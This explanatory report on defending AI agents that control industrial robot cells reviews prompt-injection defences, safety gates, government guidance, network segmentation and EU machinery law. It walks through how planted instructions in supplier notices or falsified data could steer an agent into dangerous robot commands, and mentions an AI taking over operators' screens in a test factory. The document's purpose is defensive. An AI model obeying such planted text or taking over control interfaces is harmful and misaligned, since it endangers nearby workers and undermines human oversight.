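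When Prudentia needs the text, it can ask the user to endorse the document instead of approving each action that follows. For a harmless email that lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. This reduces approval fatigue, but if the user endorses a malicious email by mistake, all ten actions go ahead.

Earlier protective designs of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Kolluri and colleagues object that the unprotected agent in this comparison acts freely, while real products ask a person before taking consequential actions. They therefore also measured how many tasks each design completed without any human approval. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have long surpassed.

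| Design | Tasks completed without human approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Adds data labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. In a separate test on simulated websites, planted instructions diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia.

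This perfect score depends on correct labels. The design also relies on the user and the tools being trustworthy, and it does not address hallucinations. Labelling would be harder in a factory, where much of the dangerous information comes from the plant's own equipment. In Dorzhiev's experiment, the false range readings went into the system prompt, which a designer would normally treat as trusted. An intruder could exploit the same assumption by falsifying cycle records in the production database.

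### Checking that the intended change happened

Even a legitimate request can have the wrong effect. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the engineering software that companies use to design products, simulate them and keep the official versions. Their framework covers a single company and excludes physical safety certification, so it cannot establish that a robot is safe to stand next to.

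The paper's main example is an agent that redesigns a battery's cooling plate. One change widens the plate's channels from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program may save the file and report success even though the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. A simulation may also run without errors on the old shape. In both cases, the tool's success message confirms only that the command ran.

Wang and colleagues divide the necessary checks into eight control domains. In the table, "mesh" means the grid of small cells used for a simulation's calculations.

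| Control domain | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, authority and capability | Whether this agent may do this job with this tool | The proof that the agent can use the simulator has expired |
| Intent, obligations and planning | Whether the plan covers every requirement | The plan omits the pressure drop |
| Candidates, capabilities and composition | Whether the steps work in combination | The simulation runs before the new mesh exists |
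| Invocation and execution | Whether the tool receives the right inputs | The tool reads millimetres as metres |
| Actual effects and binding | What changed in the design | The file is new but the width is old |
| Diagnosis, evidence and judgment | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Two agreeing reports rely on the same faulty mesh |
| Activation, use and disclosure | Whether the result may become official now | Another task has changed the official design in the meantime |
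| Recovery and evolution | Whether earlier results still apply | The agent resumes from a checkpoint for the old shape |

The researchers tested four sets of controls on 29 hazardous changes. A system that relied on the tools' success messages accepted all 29. Adding version checks reduced this to 26, and isolating unfinished work reduced it to 22. The full set of engineering rules accepted none. It rejected 22, held four because information was missing, and sent three back because the official design had changed. When the researchers removed the check on actual effects, all four hazards in that domain were accepted again.

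These 29 cases form a closed set that matches the rules, so the zero shows that the software follows its specification. Wang and colleagues state that the zero is not a safety probability. A hazard that no rule covers could still get through.

The strict rules also delay sound changes and send more tasks to a person. When each of four required pieces of information had a 20% chance of being missing, the system held 55.5% of the sound changes until the information returned, and it accepted no hazardous ones. A version that treated missing information as a pass accepted 48 of 200 hazardous changes. In another test, a language model completed 54 of 72 tasks under the full rules, with 18 tasks sent to a person and no hazardous changes allowed. Under a weaker set of rules, it completed 52 tasks, with four sent to a person and 16 hazardous changes allowed.

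A test with real design tools revealed a weakness in the checks. An agent moved the centre of a bracket's mounting hole to 120.5 millimetres on a plate about 120 millimetres long. The design program correctly recorded that the mounting interface was no longer intact. But the adapter, the software that passed this result to the rules, always reported a match, and the bracket became an official design. The design program recorded the same failure for all 18 bracket designs that the agents committed, yet an audit script passed 17 of them. After the researchers corrected the adapter, the checks rejected all 18 in a replay and accepted a normal bracket.

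In a robot cell, an adapter that always reported "250" after a speed change would defeat a read-back in the same way. The plant should therefore test the read-back with a deliberately wrong value and confirm that it raises an alarm.

### Testing a plan against rules and the current cell

Wang and colleagues' checks apply to files, which don't change while software examines them. A robot cell changes while the agent is computing, so a check must also use the cell's current state.

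*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks each command before the robot carries it out. A language model lists possible hazards, and other software matches them to human-written templates. Under fixed rules, SafeGate then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, consults a person if important information is missing, and otherwise authorises it. Each authorised task comes with conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. A solver, which works out whether logical conditions can hold together, helps to enforce them.

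Across 230 test commands, 30 simulated scenarios and trials on a real robot, SafeGate accepted fewer defective commands than the systems it was compared with and still accepted most harmless ones. Its templates draw on a standard for personal care robots, so a factory would need its own templates. The gate also depends on the language model's hazard list, so if a planted instruction led the model to omit a hazard, the fixed rules would not catch it.

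Manufacturing rules can be more specific, such as fixing the order of operations or forbidding two of them from overlapping. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes a system that translates written rules of this kind into temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events, and checks a language model's plan against them. Its assembly scenarios involve two to four robots. The survey by Huang and colleagues cites a method that also uses a current model of the surroundings and reduced unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, supports leaving fixed safety limits to conventional monitors and using the model for judgements that depend on context.

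A command can also become unsafe after it is checked but before it is carried out. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decides to restart a conveyor at a collaborative assembly station. While the command is awaiting confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still valid in form, but it would start the conveyor while someone is working on it.

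The XAIR software requires each command to include a validity period and the conditions it depends on, such as the line running and the gripper being open. XAIR checks these conditions again just before releasing the command. The plant can add conditions that the agent cannot remove. This proved necessary in the tests, because when a command omitted the condition that the line is running, XAIR released it after every pause.

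D'Agati and colleagues used emulated and physical cells with software controllers to test where the last check should run. A check on a copy of the cell's state always left a gap, because it missed pauses that came from a few to more than 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller, in the same cycle that carries out the command, closed the gap.

The controller can simply check that the line is running, or it can compare version numbers that increase whenever the state changes. The version number also reveals that somebody paused and restarted the line in the meantime. But if every sensor reading increases the number, the controller rejects many good commands. For updates that arrive at random, the probability of rejecting a valid command is

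**1 − e^(−λΔ)**

where λ is the number of updates per second and Δ is the time between the two version readings. With 100 updates a second and a gap of 20 milliseconds, the controller would reject 86% of valid commands. If the number covered only the line and gripper, and these changed once every ten seconds, it would reject 0.2%.

XAIR never holds back a stop command, which also cancels earlier commands to the same machine that have not yet passed their last check. Emergency stops bypass XAIR. XAIR records separately whether it released a command and whether the machine confirmed the effect. D'Agati and colleagues assume that the programs sending commands may be faulty but not malicious, and they leave physical safety to the safety controller. If an agent were hijacked, a plant could therefore rely only on the conditions it had made mandatory, and it would need to authenticate every program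 that sends commands or updates the cell's state.

### A request to raise the arm's speed

Suppose the agent in the housing cell asks to raise the arm's speed from 250 to 400 millimetres per second. The two one-metre moves would take five seconds instead of eight, so the cell would make about 97 housings an hour instead of 90. The arm would also have 2.56 times as much kinetic energy. The agent bases its request on the cycle records and on a supplier's notice that describes 400 as safe for this gripper.

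The agent signs its request with its own account and names the production manager's task that led to it. The receiving software verifies both, so investigators can later tell the agent's actions from the manager's.

The agent's role lets it propose a speed for this program. It cannot write to the safety controller, change other programs or run its own code on the server.

**Data origin.** The supplier's notice is untrusted, so the request cannot proceed on that basis. A technician could endorse the notice after checking it with the supplier. Here, the agent instead recalculates the speed from the cycle records alone, in a new session without the notice, and gets the same result.

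**Cell state.** The PLC accepts a new speed only if the arm is stationary, the cell is empty, the expected part is in production and the current setting is still 250. It reads these conditions from its own inputs, not from the agent's description.

The safety controller enforces a hard limit of 250 millimetres per second, the speed covered by the risk assessment. It therefore rejects the request for 400, regardless of what the agent or the production manager thinks. A safety engineer could repeat the assessment, including measurements of contact force and stopping distance, and might then allow 400 while a safety scanner detects nobody nearby and keep 250 otherwise. A technician would then enter the new limits through a route that the agent cannot use, and test them.

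**Approval.** The agent submits the request again. Somebody other than the production manager sees the exact command, including the program, the old and new values and the source of the data. Conventional software produces this display, so the agent cannot describe one change and submit another. The approval covers only this command and expires after ten minutes. Before applying the command, the PLC checks the cell's state again, because somebody may have entered the cell during the wait.

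In the read-back check, separate software reads the speed from the robot controller. Because an intruder could have falsified what a screen shows, the technician then runs the arm with nobody in the cell and times a one-metre move, which should take about 2.5 seconds plus the time to speed up and slow down.

**Rollback.** If the reading or the timing is wrong, the technician stops the arm, restores 250 and repeats both checks. If the connection fails during the change, the software first checks which value the controller holds. Wang and colleagues recommend the same check for design tools, because a command that is resent without checking can run twice.

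The table compares these steps with the attacks in the earlier cases. The comparison is an inference, since none of the experiments tested all eight steps together.

| Step | Attack it would stop | Attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An intruder's program that sends speed commands without a valid account | The PolyScope flaw, which gave access to the controller without a password |
| Permission | A hijacked agent that tries to raise the safety limit | A planted notice that leads to a permitted request |
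| Data origin | False limits in a data sheet, an email or a note in front of the camera | Falsified cycle records that carry a trusted label |
| Cell state | An old start command that an intruder sends again while a worker's hands are in the fixture | False sensor readings that make an occupied cell look empty |
| Hard limit | Any attack that depends on excessive speed near a person | A sharp edge facing the worker, a weak grip or a gripper that opens early |
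| Approval | A misleading summary, or a request from the manager's stolen account | A plausible wrong value that the technician accepts |
| Read-back | A false speed on the operator display | A change that an intruder makes after the test |
| Rollback | A false setting that would affect every later job | An instruction in the agent's memory that causes the same request again |

Most of these steps take seconds or minutes, which is acceptable for a setting that rarely changes. They are too slow to check each movement of an arm that a neural network steers from camera images, because the network outputs a new movement for every frame. An attacker who alters those images does not need to request a new speed, so only the limits in the safety controller would still apply.

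## Government guidance on AI in industrial control

Nine government agencies have recommended several of the same limits for AI in industrial plants. CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, and published it in December 2025. The guidance is voluntary, unlike machinery law. It is written for owners of critical infrastructure such as waterworks, but factories can use it too.

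The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand the particular risks of AI, use it in OT only where it suits the job better than an established tool, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. These principles would apply to almost any industrial software, but the detailed advice under them matters more for a cobot cell because some of it determines whether an AI agent can act at all.

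### An assistant and an agent under the guidance

Suppose the housing cell has an assistant that answers technicians' questions and an agent that chooses and starts robot programs and adjusts the arm's speed within the safety limit of 250 millimetres per second.

**Safety decisions.** The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can hallucinate. The assistant could show a technician the page of the risk assessment that gives the speed limit, but it should not tell a worker that it is safe to reach into the gripper. The agent could not change the safety limit or decide whether the cell is empty. This restriction makes the agent only slightly less useful, since a laser scanner and a safety controller can detect people faster and more reliably.

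Deciding what counts as a safety decision is harder. The agencies define safety as physical safety, so choosing the gripping force or which way a sharp edge faces might count. An agent barred from every such choice could do very little. But if the rule covers only the safety controller's settings, the agent could still injure someone through its choice of force or orientation. A plant could use its risk assessment to decide, and bar the agent from changing any setting that the assessment relies on to protect people.

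The agencies are less definite about AI other than language models, saying it "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently. It is therefore unclear how the guidance applies to Neuromeka's monitor, the neural network that slows or stops a robot near people.

**One-way data transfer.** The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data to the AI system, which has no standing connection into the OT network. The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction. It can be an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the other. An intruder who takes over the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the diode. The plant also gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so the sending software may have to repeat messages.

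The assistant works almost as well this way. The cell sends out its cycle records and fault codes, and the assistant answers from a copy of them. The agent, however, becomes an advisory system, because it can choose a program but a technician has to start it. To keep acting, the agent would have to run inside the OT network, probably on a smaller, less capable model than a hosted one. Job orders and suppliers' documents would then have to be brought into that network, and any of them could contain a planted instruction.

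**A person in the loop.** The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop. If the agent changes programs six times in an eight-hour shift and waits five minutes for a technician's approval each time, the cell loses 45 of its 720 housings, or about 6%. A technician could avoid most of this loss by approving the day's sequence in the morning, though the PLC would still have to check the cell before each start. People also often approve plausible mistakes, as the experiments on wrong advice showed.

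Attackers can also fake an approval. Help Net Security reports that one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with the help of deepfakes. Plant staff often approve changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice. This is another reason to route approvals through one authenticated system.

The AI system should have its own identity, so that logs distinguish it from people and ordinary machines. The assistant would get a read-only account, and the agent would get one that can send only its few commands. This is less convenient than the agent using a technician's account, which has wider permissions. After a prompt injection, the log would show that the agent started a program, but not why. The agencies therefore also want plants to log the AI system's inputs and outputs, which could lead an investigator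 to the document that prompted the command.

Plants should set thresholds at which they stop using the AI system and return to conventional automation or manual work. In the housing cell, technicians would go back to the manufacturer's manual, and the PLC would run the last approved program. This fallback does not limit the agent in normal operation, but the plant has to keep the old method working and let people practise it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. That figure covers many kinds of industry, and an assembly cell is easier to run by hand than a power grid.

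### Gaps for robots near people

The December guidance mentions robotics only as a field that uses machine learning. Its examples of physical danger are chemicals, dams, wastewater and traffic, and it has no advice for people who work within reach of a machine.

The person who approves a command in a cobot cell may be the worker about to reach into the fixture, whereas the person approving one in a control room usually sits far from the equipment. Pressing "approve" in the cell could start the arm next to that worker. A plant could put the button out of the arm's reach or program the PLC to block the start until the cell is empty.

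Returning to conventional control is also more complicated. The agencies want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, and they leave each sector to apply its own safe states. If the agent's server fails while the arm is carrying a housing, whether the PLC should finish the cycle or stop the arm at once depends on where the arm and the worker are.

The agencies recommend testing in simple simulations first and moving to real hardware before production. They note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. In a cobot cell, physical effects nearly always need modelling, since a virtual controller would not show that a housing slips when the arm accelerates.

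The guidance's main worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It has read-only access to OT data, and the risk the agencies list is that the plant replaces equipment too early. The agencies give no comparable example of an AI agent that moves something. They also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly assume an IT environment.

### Later advice on agents

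In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), with the Australian government's cyber security centre as lead author. It covers language-model agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for the governance of AI in OT. Neither document therefore fully covers an agent that acts in a robot cell.

The May advice recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A plant that applied this literally would exclude many such agents, including any that start a robot arm beside a worker, but could still use an agent to draft shift reports.

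Some of its technical advice would still help in a cell. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking an agent's permission at every action, since an attacker can exploit an approval stored at start-up. They also say agents should not be able to change their own permissions, and suggest separate roles for reading and acting. In the housing cell, one agent could read suppliers' notices and pass only a part number from a fixed list to a second agent, which sends commands to the PLC. FIDES similarly keeps untrusted text away from its planner.

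On 8 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a guide to OT security for defence networks, which MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* describes. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT creates new risks and more places to attack. ExecutiveGov also reports that an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so searches for later US documents may need the new term.

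### Zones, conduits and zero trust

Much of this advice assumes that a plant has already divided its network. The usual method comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers group devices with similar security needs into zones, which are connected by communication paths called conduits. They give each zone a target security level, from 1 for protection against casual or accidental misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Then they decide what each conduit may carry and block everything else.

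The housing cell could have an office zone, an AI zone for the agent's server, a cell zone for the PLC and robot controller, and a safety zone. The table gives one possible set of rules for an agent that is allowed to act.

| Conduit | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Office to AI | Job orders, suppliers' documents | Remote logins |
| Cell to AI | Cycle records, fault codes | Everything else |
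| AI to cell | A program number, a speed up to 250 millimetres per second | New programs, files, all other commands |
| Safety to cell | Stop signals, the safety controller's status | Everything else |

No conduit runs from the AI zone to the safety zone, or from either zone to the internet. This design does not use the one-way transfer that the agencies prefer, because the agent has to send commands into the cell.

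Zero trust goes further by assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network. The system therefore trusts no device merely because of its location, and it keeps checking who is requesting what. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published with four other US departments and agencies in April 2026, explains how to apply this to industrial equipment. It describes segmentation, the division of a network into zones, as "not foolproof" because people bridge isolated networks, misconfigure them or permit too much traffic.

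It recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The agent could then write to the requested-speed field but not to the neighbouring field that records whether a part is in the fixture. The April guide also recommends separating control systems from safety systems. If an old controller cannot check identities, the plant can protect it externally, for example with a gateway that authenticates the agent before passing on its commands.

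CISA and its partners reject applying office security methods wholesale to operational technology (OT), partly because added checks can delay equipment that depends on timing. In the housing cell, a command to stop the arm should not have to pass through such checks. They also call emergency access "non-negotiable", so a plant needs to prepare a way to bypass the login in an emergency.

Its procedure for changes would severely restrict an agent. Engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review each change, and the plant makes a full backup immediately before and after it. An agent that tried a new speed every hour would need eight reviews and 16 backups in an eight-hour shift. The plant could instead review a range of speeds once, such as 150 to 250 millimetres per second, and let the agent choose within it. The agent would keep most of its usefulness, provided every speed in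 the range is safe for every part and program it can select.

### The dispute over segmentation

Scott Reynolds is a former president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the IEC 62443 standards with the IEC. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he argues that a plant that follows existing security methods should have "little risk from embedded AI". The network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the rules allow it. Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell agrees that AI does not fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

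This argument is strong for AI built into a control product. Suppose a supplier adds an AI fault detector to the robot controller, and the detector tries to send production data to the supplier's cloud. Nobody has permitted that connection, so it fails even if the plant does not know the controller contains AI.

Others in the same article want more safeguards. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty points out that the designers of older control systems did not plan for AI components or outside integrations, and he recommends checking the models and plug-ins as well as the network. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which also sells OT security products, would deny AI tools direct access to production equipment and have a person approve their recommendations. The companies on both sides have products to sell, so their positions are weak evidence by themselves.

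Segmentation and zero trust are more compatible than they may sound. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that ISA published its own account in August 2024 of how IEC 62443 can achieve zero trust aims. It is still disputed whether any of these rules can contain an agent that must both read office documents and command a machine.

### A poisoned notice on a permitted connection

A hypothetical example can test both positions. A supplier's notice about a new seal contains a planted instruction, and the agent reads the notice through the permitted conduit from the office.

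First, the attacker tries to make the agent double the safety limit and send the robot programs to an outside address. Both attempts fail even if the language model follows the instructions, because the agent has no connection to the safety controller or the internet. Segmentation also stops the agent from reaching the neighbouring cells. Reynolds's approach works here even if nobody recognises the instructions as malicious.

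The attacker then rewrites the notice to require program 7 for the new seal. Program 7 is a genuine program for a longer part, and the risk assessment allows it only when nobody is at the fixture. The agent requests it while a worker is pressing in a seal. The request comes from the right account, has the right format and crosses a conduit that permits program numbers. The arm stays below 250 millimetres per second but takes a path that brings the housing's sharp edge past the worker's face.

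Most of the extra measures would miss this too. The agent would pass a zero trust check because it is genuine. A technician might approve the request because the supplier's notice appears to explain it. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits and capping how fast they change. These checks suit speeds and pressures, but a program number can be wrong without being too high or changing too fast. He also suggests flagging anything outside the normal operating range, which might catch program 7 if it had never run with housings before.

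Data labels like those of Kolluri and colleagues would hold the request, but they would also hold requests based on genuine notices, so the agent would need a technician whenever a supplier changed a part.

A check inside the PLC could block the request without evaluating the notice. The PLC would compare the program with the part in production and refuse program 7 while the cell is making housings or anyone is at the fixture. This resembles what CISA's April guide calls specification-based detection, in which engineers define the valid behaviours in advance, except that here the PLC also blocks the command. Reynolds could fairly reply that IEC 62443 still covers this, since another part of the series requires control systems to validate inputs that affect the process. But someone still has to write the rule for this cell, because defining zones and conduits does not produce it. If the rule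 allows only one program for each part, the agent can still decide when to start a batch but not how the arm moves.

An agent that crosses from IT to OT therefore needs the extra rule, and segmentation limits how far any damage can spread if the rule is wrong. The same notice could also affect the arm if the assistant bases its advice on it and a technician believes that advice, so the PLC's check should also apply to programs that people select by hand.

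## Robot safety standards and product law

A PLC rule that blocks program 7 while someone is at the fixture protects the worker only if someone is responsible for writing, testing and updating it. Robot safety standards and product law assign such responsibilities, though mostly in terms that predate AI agents.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the biggest change from the 2011 edition is that the standard now states requirements that were previously implied. Shea led the group that revised the standard and works for Universal Robots.

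The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required only a few. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of the new Part 1, includes speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and a single point of control. A single point of control means that nobody can start the arm from another device while a technician controls it from the teach pendant, so an agent's start command should have no effect during that time.

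Part 1 also sorts robots into Class I and Class II, which have different requirements for functional safety (how reliably the safety functions must work). It gives a test for the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. The class describes only the robot. Most of the collaborative requirements from ISO/TS 15066 depend on the application, so they are in Part 2.

The new cybersecurity requirements apply only where security affects robot safety. They cover a flaw that lets an intruder start the arm, but not the theft of a robot program. A plant that also wants to protect its programs needs a broader standard, such as IEC 62443.

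### Maker, integrator and factory

The table lists each company's duties separately. The standard applies to makers and integrators, while the factory's duties come mostly from workplace law. The last column is an inference about the housing cell.

| Role | Main duty | With an AI agent in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Build the safety functions and explain how to use them | Document which network services can start the arm or reach its safety settings |
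| Integrator | Assess the whole application, choose and test the safeguards, supply instructions | List the programs and speeds the agent may use, and test the most dangerous combinations |
| Factory operator | Use and maintain the cell as the instructions describe, and train workers | Keep the agent within those limits and arrange a new assessment before extending them |

The factory should receive a handbook that explains the cell's intended use, its limits of movement, how to set it up and what training people need. But as Nelson Shea points out, many factories buy the equipment and put the cell together themselves. Part 2 applies to whoever integrates the cell, so it covers these factories too, though they may not realize it. A factory that connects an agent to an existing cell could be in the same position, even if it thinks it is only installing software.

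### When an agent edits the robot program

The task program is part of the robot application, so an agent that rewrites it changes something the integrator assessed, even though the hardware is the same. The standard also requires protection to come from safety functions of known reliability, which rules out relying on an instruction that tells a language model to stay below 250 millimetres per second.

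It does not settle how much of the assessment must be repeated after an edit. Choosing an approved program for the right part, or a speed within a range the integrator has tested, should not require a new assessment, but a completely new path clearly does.

Small edits are harder to judge. Suppose the agent moves the housing's release point 5 millimetres to allow for a worn fixture. In most places this would be harmless, but if it narrows a gap beside the fixture from 27 to 22 millimetres, the arm could crush a finger, since the usual minimum gap for a finger is 25 millimetres. Part 1 has no clause on AI that a plant could use to sort such edits, so the integrator has to set the boundaries for each cell.

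### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the EU, product law adds binding duties. The main law for a robot cell is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the official correction of the date.

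Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Regulation's new requirements for protecting control systems against corruption. Manufacturers must design hardware that carries signals or data so that it prevents accidental and deliberate corruption. They must also identify and protect the software and data that the machine's compliance depends on, and make sure unauthorised interference cannot create a hazardous situation.

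In the housing cell, this clearly covers an intruder who raises the speed limit. A planted instruction is less clear-cut, because the attacker alters nothing in the machine and a genuine agent sends a permitted command. A cautious manufacturer would still include it, since either attack can hurt the worker.

Manufacturers can check most machinery for compliance themselves. However, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved for the task by a member state. So does machinery with built-in systems of this kind that perform safety functions.

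Gowling WLG concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs this assessment, but the category may be narrower. Neuromeka's network, which slows or stops the robot when people come near, learned from data before installation. If it does not keep learning in use, a manufacturer could argue that its behaviour does not evolve. That argument is weaker if the manufacturer regularly sends out retrained versions.

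The European Union treats a physical or digital change made after installation as a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including a new conformity assessment.

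Suppose an agent writes a program that moves the housing's sharp edge past the worker's face, and the plant decides to keep the program and add a light curtain. If adding the curtain requires changes to the safety controller, the plant has probably become the manufacturer. The agent cannot take on the manufacturer's duties, since the law assigns them to a "natural or legal person". If an AI supplier caused the change by updating a hosted model, the plant and the supplier could disagree about who made the change, so they should specify in their contract who is responsible.

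This definition does not cover every change that makes a cell more dangerous. If an agent lowers the gripping force so far that housings fall on people's feet, the change would probably not count as substantial, because restoring the old setting fixes the problem without a new guard. The employer would still have to protect the workers, but nobody would have to repeat the conformity assessment.

Following ISO 10218 may not be enough to show compliance with the Regulation. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Official Journal lists that standard under the relevant law. But the European edition of Part 1 and BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, match their clauses to the 2006 directive, which has no separate requirement on protection against corruption. A manufacturer may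 therefore need other evidence of this protection, such as a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, which the Regulation accepts as far as the certificate covers the requirement.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers most products with a data connection, including robot controllers. Under the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must also deal with flaws during a support period, normally at least five years, so a robot arm that runs for twenty years could be without that support for most of its life.

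The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it on 27 July 2026 and removed most of the Act's direct effect on machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies to a robot cell in the EU |
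|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Most AI Act duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report actively exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

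Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the amendment for leaving AI safety components in machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to explain why.

The concern is reasonable, but moving machinery out of the AI Act does not by itself cause the delay, because the same amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Workers near machinery would be less protected than people who use those products if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements.

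Whether the housing cell's agent falls under the future rules depends partly on the new definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. An agent that raises output would therefore not qualify by its purpose, but it could still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also reads the definition as including AI whose failure could endanger people.

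The design of a robot cell can affect whether its AI agent counts as a safety component under the AI Act. If an independent safety controller protects workers whatever the agent does, the plant can argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody. That argument fails if the agent can cause an injury by choosing the wrong program. Even then, the Act's original text classes a safety component as high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment of the product, which most robot cells do not need.

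The assistant that recommends a gripping force is even less likely to be covered. It advises a user, and if it runs on a separate tablet, it may not be a component of the machine. Yet if its advice is wrong, the robot could drop a housing on someone's foot.

### The US position

The US has no federal counterpart to this approval process for robot cells. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and OSHA can use industry standards as evidence of what an employer should have known. One such standard is ANSI R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218. The Robot Report expected a US version of the new edition later in 2025 (*ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

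A US plant can therefore let an agent edit robot programs without deciding whether the edit is a "substantial modification". But the plant has less certainty, since it may not learn whether its precautions were adequate until after an inspection or an accident. A manufacturer that sells the same robot cell in both markets will probably design it for the EU rules.

### Two analyses of the same cell

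These laws and standards expect machinery to be both safe and secure, but different specialists usually check the two. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, examined how to coordinate their work. The study was part of CSI:Cobot, a project involving the universities of York and Sheffield. It contrasts two ways of calculating risk:

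**Safety risk = likelihood × severity**

**Security risk = (threat × access) × impact**

Here, impact includes business losses and breaches of confidentiality as well as injuries. A safety engineer might estimate from failure rates that a speed limit will almost never change by accident, while a security engineer asks who would want to change it and who can reach the controller. The answers can change suddenly, as they did for many owners of Universal Robots' arms when the PolyScope flaw became public.

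Gleirscher and colleagues describe an approach in which specialists work separately but meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange findings and settle conflicts. The specialists can use their own methods, provided they know what the others need and when.

The study's spot-welding cell shows why the meetings matter. If someone enters while the robot is moving, the welder switches off and the robot adjusts its speed to the person's distance. Normal work resumes once the operator has left and acknowledged a message on the operator display. The safety analysis assumes that the acknowledgement comes from the operator, but a security engineer would ask whether an intruder could send it, as an AI model in Booz Allen's test factory might have done after taking over the operators' screen. A sensor that independently confirms the area is empty would address both the safety and the security concerns.

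Security patches can also affect safety. Gleirscher and colleagues note that people rarely consider these effects, and that a supplier may deliver a patch only as a finished program that nobody at the plant can inspect. A plant that fixes the PolyScope flaw should therefore compare the safety settings before and after the update and measure the arm's stopping time and distance again, because the old safety distances would be too short if the arm stopped more slowly.

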